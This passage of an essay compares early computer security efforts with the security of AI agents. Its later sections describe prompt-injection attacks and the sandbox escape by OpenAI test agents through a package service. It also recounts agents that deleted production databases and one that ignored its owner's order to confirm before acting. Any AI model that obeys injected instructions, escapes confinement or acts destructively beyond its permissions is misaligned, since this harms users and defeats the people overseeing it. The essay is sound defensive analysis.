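| C2 | The system records which user did what |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "Secret", and the system enforces the two Bell-LaPadula rules |
| B2 | The rules cover everything users can reach, and the maker looks for hidden ways to signal between programs |
| B3 | A simple, protected core checks every access, like Anderson's reference monitor |
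| A1 | The maker uses mathematical methods to show that the design obeys the policy |

The hidden signals in class B2 can be simple. A program that has read a secret might fill the disk to send a 1 and leave space on it to send a 0. Another program, which isn't allowed to read the secret, can receive the message by checking whether the disk is full.

The Orange Book expected companies to start at C2 and work upwards. Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, of which 60 ended in C2 or B1 and only 15 in B2 or above. Some of those 15 were for new versions of a product that had already passed. By 1990 the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or higher were Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP.

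Few customers wanted the top grades. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. DEC began planning an A1 system in 1981, but outside customers did not fully test it until late 1989. By then its hardware was dated, and it could not connect to Ethernet, the usual office network. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it because too few people would buy it. Export controls would also have limited foreign sales.

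The government was an unreliable customer too. Schaefer, who co-wrote the book, recalls that a purchasing officer refused to let the Air Force require a B2 system. The officer considered the requirement anticompetitive because Multics was the only such system available. Schaefer and his colleagues could not even persuade most of the managers at their own evaluation centre to use the products it had rated.

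The evaluations made matters worse. When evaluators asked what a term meant, the people who had written the criteria often found that they disagreed. Settling a question could take weeks or years, and the answer usually added a requirement. Some companies gave up because their hardware became obsolete while they waited. IBM's RACF, which an early draft of the criteria used as an example of C2, received only C1. Lipner says RACF did not ensure that new files were free of old data, while Schaefer says it let customers turn off the record of users' actions.

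The Bell-LaPadula rules also suited few users. Suppose an officer reads a Top Secret message and then sends a note about lunch to a colleague who has only Secret clearance. The system can't check whether the note contains secrets, so it blocks the note. Designers could exempt some programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee. Lipner reports that when the Naval Research Laboratory studied military email, a system based on the model proved almost unusable.

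In a May 2026 reply to Denny on the Internet-history mailing list, Bill Ricker recalled working alongside David Bell and Len LaPadula at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the government. He described the government's reasoning for making their academic model a national requirement as "we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this". Ricker said both men more or less disclaimed responsibility for that decision. They had meant the model as a first step in learning to reason about whether a system's design fits a policy.

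This is a colleague's memory of events about four decades earlier, but the email study supports its substance. The Orange Book is therefore a good example of what people who favour waiting fear. It made a policy for classified documents on shared mainframes part of a standard just as people were moving to networked personal computers. A less rigid standard could have still required a small, well-tested core but let buyers choose the policy. Later standards took that approach, but Schaefer rejects it because buyers could not easily compare products that met different sets of requirements.

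### Wi-Fi's first encryption

The engineers who designed the 1997 Wi-Fi standard knew they had to prevent eavesdropping, since anyone nearby can pick up a radio signal. They called their protection WEP, for Wired Equivalent Privacy.

WEP combines each message with a key stream, a sequence of random-looking bits that the sender and receiver both generate from a shared key. The combining operation, written ⊕, gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Applying the same key stream again restores the message. Suppose a network sends the letter N and later the letter Y, using the same key stream both times:

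```
                  First message    Second message
Letter            01001110 (N)     01011001 (Y)
Key stream        10110100         10110100
Sent by radio     11111010         11101101
```

An eavesdropper who combines the two transmissions gets 00010111. The key stream has cancelled out:

(N ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (Y ⊕ *K*) = N ⊕ Y

If the eavesdropper knows that the first letter was N, they can combine its code, 01001110, with 00010111 to get 01011001, which is Y, without needing the key. Attackers can often guess part of a message because internet packets begin in predictable ways. They can also email the victim a text they wrote and wait for the network to transmit it.

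WEP's designers tried to prevent reuse by mixing a different 24-bit number into the key for each packet. There are only 2^24 such numbers, about 16.8 million. A network that sends 1,500-byte packets at 5 million bits a second runs out after

2^24 × 1,500 × 8 / 5,000,000 ≈ 40,000 seconds

or about 11 hours, and then has to repeat itself. Some Wi-Fi cards repeated much sooner because they started again from zero whenever someone switched them on. WEP also sent the numbers unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could see which packets shared a key stream.

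Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, traced these and other flaws to misuse of standard cryptographic tools. They announced their findings in early 2001. They judged all the attacks practical with cheap equipment in a public summary, *Security of the WEP algorithm*, and advised people not to rely on WEP. That August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described how to work out the key itself by listening to enough traffic, and other researchers soon did this on a real network.

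The danger of reusing a key stream had been known for at least 56 years when the standard appeared. *Intercepting mobile communications* cites a lecture by William Tutte, one of Britain's wartime codebreakers. In 1941 a German operator sent nearly the same long message twice with the same settings, which let the British recover the key stream and eventually work out the design of the machine. The engineers behind WEP could have addressed this danger before the public used Wi-Fi, given a cryptographer to check their work and time to act on the advice.

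WEP still succeeded commercially, because makers built it into almost all Wi-Fi equipment and buyers couldn't see the fault. An improved system arrived in 2003, and much of the existing equipment could run it after a software update. The retailer TJX was still using WEP in stores when thieves broke into its systems in 2005.

### Java applets

In 1995 Sun Microsystems released the Java programming language with a browser that could run **applets**, small programs downloaded from web pages. Netscape soon added Java to the leading browser. Sun's engineers knew that opening a web page does not mean trusting its author, so they restricted applets from the start. In Netscape's browser, an applet could not use the owner's files and could connect only to the server it came from. Java itself checked array bounds and prevented programs from accessing arbitrary memory addresses. A component called the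 SecurityManager allowed or blocked risky requests.

Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found many ways around these restrictions. One defeated the rule about connections. The browser looked up the addresses of the applet's home server and those of the machine that the applet wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists had any address in common. This is how an attacker could exploit the check:

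1. The applet comes from a server at address A. The attacker wants to reach a company's internal mail server at address M.
2. An employee opens the attacker's page, and the applet asks to connect to a name that the attacker owns.
3. The attacker's own directory server tells the browser that this name belongs to both M and A.
4. The browser finds A on both lists and allows the connection, and the applet connects to M.

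The researchers built an applet that did this and then used an old flaw in a mail program to run commands. The browser could have prevented the attack by recording the address that actually supplied the applet.

Other faults broke rules specialists had known for decades. Programmers had to remember to call the SecurityManager before each dangerous operation, and if they forgot, the applet got access, the opposite of default-deny. Early versions of Sun's software contained unchecked buffers, years after the Morris worm. An applet could also make Java treat one type of data as another, and so change the SecurityManager's own records. Sun and Netscape had fixed the flaw in the connection rule, but this attack reopened it.

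Dean and colleagues also complained that neither browser came with a formal security policy, so nobody could say exactly what a correct version should do. Writing one would have been hard, because nobody yet knew which applets people would want. A video-call applet, for example, needs the same access as one that spies on conversations. Dean and colleagues suggested a light that no applet could switch off while the camera was on, and a file window, controlled by the browser, that would give the applet only the file the user picked. They predicted that users who had to answer too many security questions would stop reading them. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues later objected in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* that systems like Java held every program to one restrictive policy. They wanted designs that could enforce policies written after a product had shipped.

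Attackers were still exploiting Java in browsers more than 15 years after its release. In 2012 the Flashback malware used a Java flaw to infect about 600,000 Macs. Oracle, which owned Java by then, had already fixed the flaw, but Apple had not yet sent the fix to its customers. Browser makers eventually stopped supporting applets, and OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) removed the last support for them from Java 26.

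### Browser and smartphone sandboxes

A **sandbox** is an environment that limits what a program can do, even after an attacker has taken control of it. Google's Chrome browser, released in September 2008, built one around the part most likely to contain flaws, the programs called renderers that do the complicated work of interpreting web pages. The operating system denies renderers direct access to the user's files, and a separate program handles files and network connections for them. When someone uploads a photo, this separate program displays the list of files and gives the renderer only the chosen one. An attacker who takes over a renderer usually needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox.

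Chrome's designers could test this idea against years of attacks on other browsers. In 2008 Adam Barth, Collin Jackson, Charles Reis and Google's Chrome team examined the flaws reported in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the previous year. They estimated that Chrome's design would have contained attacks using about 70 percent of the flaws that let an attacker run any program. This was the designers' own estimate, but outsiders also found Chrome difficult to break. At Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest, competitors broke into rival browsers from 2009 but did not break into Chrome until 2012. The early results are weaker evidence than they seem, because competitors preferred easy targets and nobody attacked Chrome in 2011. In a contest that Google held the same month as the 2012 Pwn2Own, one winner had to combine six flaws to escape Chrome's sandbox.

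Chrome's first sandbox had gaps. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside it because they would not have worked inside, and one renderer could hold pages from several websites, so an attacker might steal data from one site through another. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, an attack that reads memory that should be inaccessible by exploiting the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Few browser designers could have foreseen it in 2008. Google was already working on giving each site its own renderer, and switched this on for nearly all desktop users later in 2018, which increased memory use by about 10 percent.

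Phones followed a similar course. Apple's first iPhone, in June 2007, did not accept apps from other companies, and Apple's own programs ran with full control of the device. Researchers took one over through its browser within weeks. That October Steve Jobs announced that outside developers could write apps, but said Apple needed until February to release the tools because it also wanted to protect users from malicious software. When the App Store opened in July 2008, the iPhone kept each outside app's files separate from those of other apps. Android phones, which went on sale that October, kept apps out of one another's files by giving each app its own user account, as Unix had long done for people.

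A worm that spread in November 2009 provides some evidence that Apple's restrictions protected iPhones. It infected only phones whose owners had removed the restrictions and installed a remote-login program without changing the default password. Prices also suggest that phones became hard to attack. In 2015 a company that buys undisclosed flaws offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone from a web page or text message. In 1972 James Anderson had estimated the cost of attacking a typical system at $3,000, which is less than $20,000 in 2015 money. An advertised price is only a rough guide to what an attack costs, and wealthy attackers can pay it. In 2016 researchers found a government's spyware using three previously unknown flaws to take over an iPhone after its owner tapped a link.

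The makers were slower to work out what apps should be allowed to do. Until 2012 any iPhone app could copy the owner's address book without permission. That February a programmer noticed that the social network Path was uploading users' contacts, and Apple began to require permission in September. Android at first showed users a list of all the permissions an app requested, and they had to accept the whole list before installing it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17 percent of users looked at the list, much as Dean and colleagues had predicted for applets. From 2015 Android asked users about sensitive permissions when an app first needed them.

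### Foresight, execution and adoption

| System | What designers knew about its use | Did the protection hold? | Did people adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multics | A fair amount, from an earlier shared computer | Better than its competitors', but testers broke in | Rarely |
| Orange Book | Much about military secrecy, little about networked offices | Few systems reached the top grades | Widely at C2, rarely at B2 or above |
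| WEP | Nearly all they needed | No | Very widely |
| Java applets | The danger, but not which applets people would want | Only with repeated repairs | Widely at first, then not at all |
| Browser and phone sandboxes | A great deal, from personal computers and older browsers | Mostly, though expensive attacks succeed | Almost everywhere |

The best support for the view that security has to wait comes from cases where designers failed to foresee what security would require. The clearest examples are the Orange Book's secrecy rules and Apple's decision to leave the address book open to apps. In both cases, the designers chose the wrong permissions, but the mechanism for enforcing permissions remained useful. Apple could protect the address book with a software update because iPhones already isolated apps from one another.

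WEP and the applet connection rule failed because of mistakes in execution, although their designers had identified the right danger. Outsiders found the mistakes by studying and testing the designs, and could have done so before release. These cases count against the idea that early security has to fail for lack of experience, but they also show that knowing the danger and starting early are not enough. The Multics break-in is a similar case, although its evaluators thought that ordinary repairs would not be enough and that Honeywell needed to redesign the core.

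The highest Orange Book grades give the most support to the view that incentives decide the outcome. DEC stopped work on its nearly finished product because it expected too few sales. Multics supports that view less clearly, since cost and inconvenience also put buyers off. Phones suggest that people will accept strong protection when it comes with something they want for other reasons, since hardly anyone bought an iPhone for its sandbox. Karger and Schell noticed a similar effect on a smaller scale. Honeywell included its security improvements in every copy of Multics, so application developers had to make their software work with the controls. Other companies sold such controls as an option, and many developers never learned that they existed.

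Phone makers also had the advantage of a fresh start, which is easy to mistake for better understanding. Unlike Windows, the App Store opened with no old programs that new restrictions could break. Android ran each app under a separate account, using a Unix feature older than the personal computer, so its designers did not need decades of experience with viruses to invent the mechanism. That experience may have helped them persuade phone companies and app developers that every app should run that way.

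## AI agents: a technology whose limits are still being learned

When Android's designers gave each app a separate account, they already knew roughly what an app was: a program written to do particular things. The makers of AI agents know less about what an agent will do, because its actions depend on the user's request, the text it reads along the way, and a language model whose behaviour its own developers cannot reliably predict.

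The machinery around the model is simple. One of the two engineers who wrote the internet's 2003 advice on threat models explains it in a guide for policymakers, Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), using the example of an agent that books meetings:

1. The user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob.
2. A program called the wrapper sends the request to the model, along with a list of tools and a description of each one.
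3. The model replies with a specially formatted message naming the tool it wants, in this case one that checks calendars.
4. The wrapper runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.
5. The model asks for a second tool, which sends the invitations, and then tells the user that the meeting is booked.

A developer can give an agent a new ability by adding a tool and describing it in ordinary English. Some tools can run any command on the user's computer, so an agent with only a few tools may still have almost unlimited access to it.

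### Prompt injection

An AI model receives the user's request and the material it has to read as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model may still follow an instruction it finds in the material, which is called prompt injection.

In 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, demonstrated it on Comet, a rival browser with a built-in agent from the company Perplexity. Second Thoughts describes the attack:

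1. The researchers posted a comment on the discussion site Reddit that contained instructions in white text on a white background.
2. Playing the part of an ordinary user, they asked Comet to summarise the page.
3. Comet gave its model the text of the page without separating it from the user's request. The model received no information about colour, so the hidden text looked like any other text.
4. The model followed the hidden instructions. It generated a temporary password for the user's Perplexity account and shared it with the attacker.

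Someone attacking a database has to know where to put a quotation mark. The attacker here only had to write English.

When Steve Newman wrote the Second Thoughts article in 2025, he knew of no real attacks of this kind, unless one counted academics who hid requests for praise in their papers in case an AI reviewed them. Krebs on Security (2026) has since reported a real attack. The developers of Cline, an AI programming assistant, had set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub could trigger it. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a complaint about performance but included an instruction to install a package. By exploiting several other flaws as well, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed a different agent, OpenClaw, on thousands of computers without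 their owners' consent.

Willison had named prompt injection in 2022, so Cline's developers had more than three years' warning of this type of attack. The warning was specific enough to act on, since they could have denied the sorting agent permission to install anything.

### What the Model Context Protocol left optional

In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. A company that wants agents to use its database sets up an MCP server. The server sends each agent's model a written description of the tools it offers, and runs a tool when the agent calls it. By May 2026 a search of the public internet had found more than 21,000 MCP servers.

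The first version of the specification had no method for deciding who may use a server. A revision in March 2025 added one, based on the OAuth standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another, but made it optional. In June 2025, another revision required an agent's software to specify which server a login token was for, so that a malicious server could not use the token elsewhere. A revision that November let a server request extra permissions when a task needed them.

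These changes did not satisfy the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) concluded that MCP's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model". The agency compared MCP to early web protocols because MCP's designers had released it in a flexible and underspecified form. Authorization was still optional, login tokens did not have to expire, and each developer decided what records to keep. According to its documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

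The agency also worried that a server could change after a user had approved it. Researchers had shown the danger with an agent connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and a malicious server. The malicious server gave its tool a harmless description when the user installed it, then replaced that description with a malicious one after its second use. The new description induced the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the MCP registry, found that 41 percent of servers had published more than one version by August 2026. Most updates are presumably honest, but a user's approval of one version is little evidence that later versions are safe.

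For *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an independent researcher tested live servers. Padilla collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including software registries and internet scans, and on four days in July 2026 sent them the greeting that opens an MCP session. A total of 640 different servers replied properly. Padilla ran automated attacks on 414 of them, checked the serious findings by hand, and confirmed 68 vulnerabilities. One left a document-search server open to SQL injection, an attack first publicly described more than 27 years earlier. Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested that anyone could use them to run commands.

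Of the 414 servers in the study, 380, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth, but some of those required another kind of key. Padilla counted servers that offered tools to callers with no credentials for only one scan, and they made up 106 of 464, or 23 percent. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because Padilla's sample left out servers that demanded credentials before replying to the greeting.

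Padilla blames the protocol's origins. MCP was meant mainly for servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system already controls who can run a program, and in Padilla's account its designers added network connections later without safe defaults. But the first version of the specification already described network connections, so the designers had foreseen that use. They left authorization for later, even though web developers already knew how to require a login. Requiring logins would have made servers harder to set up, which could have discouraged developers from adopting the new standard.

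### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released under another name in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, edit files and run commands. Owners can add "skills", which are instructions and programs that strangers have written. By May 2026 OpenClaw was the sixth most popular project on GitHub by number of stars.

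Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default". These agents combine four things that a designer could manage separately: they read untrusted material, act without waiting for approval, accept add-ons, and often have access to files and passwords. The paper proposes better design and does not test any agent, but others had already found many problems.

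Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, wrote on X that a quick search had found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, anyone who reached a misconfigured panel could read every password and key the agent used, along with months of private messages. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. That month, with no attacker involved, OpenClaw deleted messages en masse from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Commands from her phone did not stop it, so she had to run to the computer.

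In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger concedes that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default, but argues that being open made the project safer quickly. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports. Its maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, they closed 95. Some of these described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is its purpose. Companies that used OpenClaw helped secure it, and NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent contributed engineers or other support. The team moved features out of the core program and stopped keeping passwords where the model could read them.

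He also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He complains that they had switched off OpenClaw's guardrails and then reported the results as if ordinary users faced the same risks. His main defence is that OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent". Someone who shares an agent with people they don't trust is giving those people the agent's powers.

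A separate study, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this objection by using recommended settings wherever possible. It tested 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, with up to three attempts at each. Some attacks did not apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature.

| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
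|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security as a main goal | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | As little code as possible | 7 | 8 | 1 |

OpenClaw does not use a sandbox unless the owner turns one on, and all five attacks that a sandbox should have stopped succeeded against it. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers turned it on, as its documentation recommends, and Nanobot stopped all five attacks. Nanobot's core is small enough for one person to read, and it did at least as well as the agent whose makers had put security first.

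In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker had permission to send the agent messages. Steinberger can fairly reply that OpenClaw was never meant to be shared that way. The other five attacks came through a malicious skill, which can happen even if the owner shares the agent with nobody. He might answer that a skill is supposed to run code, but phone makers had already faced the same problem with apps and had not left it to the owner's judgement.

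His figures don't show clearly how much safer OpenClaw became. He says that fewer security reports now arrive, but that may be partly because people are looking less hard. The repairs were real, though early users ran the software without them. The bugs he lists include faulty authentication, confused privileges and ways around the sandbox, all of which security specialists have known about for decades. Public use seems to have brought OpenClaw much labour and money, but little new knowledge about what to protect.

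### Eleven attacks and the old principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, revised that autumn), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that much of this was avoidable. They want designers to treat the model as an operating system treats a program, as something that may do anything and that other software must therefore confine. They examine eleven attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on commercial agents, and identify the established principle that each product broke.

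The clearest example is the attack on Amp, a programming agent that kept a list of commands it could run without asking the user. The list was in a settings file that the agent could edit. An attacker's hidden instructions told Amp to add a malicious command to the list, and Amp then ran the command automatically. In 1972, James Anderson had required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism that checks access. Amp's designers could have met that requirement by making one file read-only for the agent.

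Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a less obvious fault. It asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping" without asking. Ping checks whether another computer is reachable. It first looks up that computer's address, and the lookup goes to a server run by whoever owns the domain name. If a file on the user's machine contained the password "tulip", instructions hidden in a piece of code could get the agent to ping tulip.example.com, and the owner of example.com would receive a request containing the password.

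Claude Code's designers used something close to default-deny, but they made a mistake about one of the exceptions, the ping command. They knew what ping was for but overlooked something else it could do. They did misunderstand a capability, but it belonged to a command from 1983 and had nothing to do with AI.

A third attack planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory through a document or web page. From then on, ChatGPT sent the attacker everything the user typed, hidden in the address of an invisible image. The paper's remedy is to prevent outside material from ever writing to a data store the agent trusts, and to restrict which servers the program can contact.

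The principles are harder to apply than to name, according to the paper. All eleven attacks broke the rule that secret information must not flow to people who shouldn't have it. Designers of ordinary software can enforce this rule by labelling data and tracking the labels. A language model mixes everything it reads, so for now the safe assumption is that each output carries the labels of every input. An agent that has read one private email and one stranger's web page would have to treat everything it writes afterwards as both secret and untrustworthy. A strict policy would then forbid it to send anything to anyone, including the reply its owner asked for.

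Least privilege raises a similar difficulty. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task from a sentence the user types, and may need more permissions halfway through. That sentence has to be turned into a precise policy. A second language model could do this, but an attacker might fool that model too. According to the paper, no known translation method guarantees a correct policy. This is close to the argument for waiting, because the permissions depend on uses that nobody has described yet, but here the wait lasts only until the user types a request.

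Pirch and colleagues reach similar conclusions by comparing agents to operating systems. They liken the language model to an untrusted user, the agent's own software to the core of the operating system, and the agent's tools to the requests a program makes of that core. Operating systems keep programs out of one another's memory, but none of the four agents did anything comparable. Each put the results of all its tools into the same text, where one tool's output could influence how the next was used. The researchers suggest running each tool with only the information it needs. They think established methods could fix many of the flaws, but that some abilities people want from agents are insecure by design.

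### Whether a secure design exists

Newman draws a more pessimistic conclusion from his comparison with Windows 95. He writes that secure operating systems were "already a mature science" in 1995, and that Microsoft's difficulty was moving everyone onto one. But he thinks nobody knows how to build a secure design for AI "even in principle".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument in December 2025. Programmers could end SQL injection with parameterised queries, but language models have no equivalent, so the centre warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advised designers to limit what an injected instruction can do. Rescorla, who cites this argument, wrote in July 2026 that nobody knew how to secure agents completely. He considers it the best current practice to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage.

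Tests of defences inside the model support the pessimists. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. In its autumn 2026 revision, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that protections in the model can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks, but expects persistent attackers to keep getting through. This matters more for theft than for spam, since a thief may need to succeed only once.

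Designs that restrict the agent from outside do better. One of them, CaMeL, which Google researchers and others published in 2025, uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before using a tool. It can refuse, for example, to send a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email. In its designers' tests, a protected agent completed 77 percent of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one.

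CaMeL does not stop every injection. Rescorla points out that this type of defence can keep an agent from leaking files but cannot prevent a hidden instruction from turning a bad review into a good one, because the harm in that case is in the words. CaMeL also needs someone to write the policy it enforces.

Newman acknowledges in a footnote that researchers have published ways to build secure agents, but objects that these methods either restrict the agent severely or only make attacks harder. This makes "even in principle" too strong, since a secure operating system also restricts programs. Newman's claim is stronger for agents that may read anything and do anything. Nobody knows how to secure those, though the same was true of Windows 95 programs with that much freedom.

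As of October 2026, Claude Code offered a sandbox enforced by the operating system, but using it was optional.

### What people gave their agents access to

Willison calls one dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta". If an agent can see private data, read material from strangers and send information out, an attacker can probably steal the data. This gives owners a simple test that they can apply without knowing about any particular attack. Unfortunately, an assistant that reads and answers email has all three abilities, and many people want an agent for that purpose.

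In August 2025, in a Hacker News discussion of jodoking's post *MCP Security Suite*, Willison brought up the trifecta and wondered whether more technology could solve it. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist, disagreed. He thought the trouble came from tools that put everything the model reads in one context, and that a designer could instead keep untrusted text in one context and the sensitive tools in another, with ordinary, tested code in between, much as a web application does. He also predicted that "a year from now we'll be floored" that people had simply pointed agents at a production database, the live one a business runs on.

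AI Eng Simplified's *it took 9 seconds three months of data gone*, a newsletter article, lists such an accident from the month before Ptacek wrote, when an agent from the company Replit wiped data about more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. In March 2026 an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake.

The most widely reported case came within the year, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes. It used a key with full control of the company's hosting account and, in nine seconds, deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent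 Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

Ptacek was right about the access, though the details differ a little from what he described. PocketOS had pointed its agent at the staging copy, but the agent could also reach the live database. It is harder to establish whether people were amazed. The founder of PocketOS clearly was, and the story spread widely, but three months later Padilla was still finding servers that offered strangers a command line. In 2026 Willison reported another case, which he had trouble believing until several sources confirmed it. Hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. They didn't use hidden instructions. Meta had enabled the assistant to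 take users through account recovery, and it did so for anyone who asked.

Least privilege would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because a task in the staging environment does not need a key to the production database. A human trainee with the same key could have done the same damage, though more slowly. Limiting the key's access and keeping a backup elsewhere do not require understanding language models.

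### Agents that got out of their test environments

In 2026 the developers of these models had failures of their own. OpenAI disclosed the most serious one in July. It happened during the company's internal training and testing, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI had put its agents in sandboxes without direct access to the internet, but they got out through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agents were pursuing the tasks that the tests had set, and no outside attacker was directing them.

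The agents' outside access was nominally default-deny, with the package service as the only exception. But that service could make requests to the internet, and the agents found that it would do so for them. They could also leave data on it for agents in other sandboxes to read, although OpenAI had meant to keep those runs apart.

OpenAI's engineers could have learned what the package service could do without knowing anything about the agents. It was ordinary software, and a part-by-part inspection like Ware's in 1967 would have included checking where it could send data. The engineers could also have copied a fixed set of packages into each sandbox beforehand and blocked all connections, though that would have ruled out tasks that needed a package they hadn't included.

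If the engineers had known what the agents could do, they would have known how urgent the inspection was. If they believed that an agent was too clumsy to exploit an indirect route, they had little reason to look for one. Ptacek thinks they should have known better. In a remark that Willison (2026) quoted that month, he said that an openly available model from 2025 could manage this kind of escape if given suitable tools, and that the news was surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, but if he is right, the relevant capability had been public for about a year.

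James Anderson avoided the question in 1972 by assuming an attacker who could write any program. Engineers who make the same assumption about an agent don't have to estimate its abilities or revise the design each time a stronger model appears. The drawback is that they are building for an attacker who may never exist.

Some people doubt that even this would be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a flaw in any sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the OpenAI sandboxes failed because they did not fully apply the established principles. One service escaped the checks and had more access than its job required. That is a fair account of this incident, but it is less reassuring as a general answer, because after any escape someone can point to a principle that the designers applied badly. The paper concedes that large, general-purpose services are difficult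 to check completely, and the agents now looking for gaps can work faster than the people Anderson hired.
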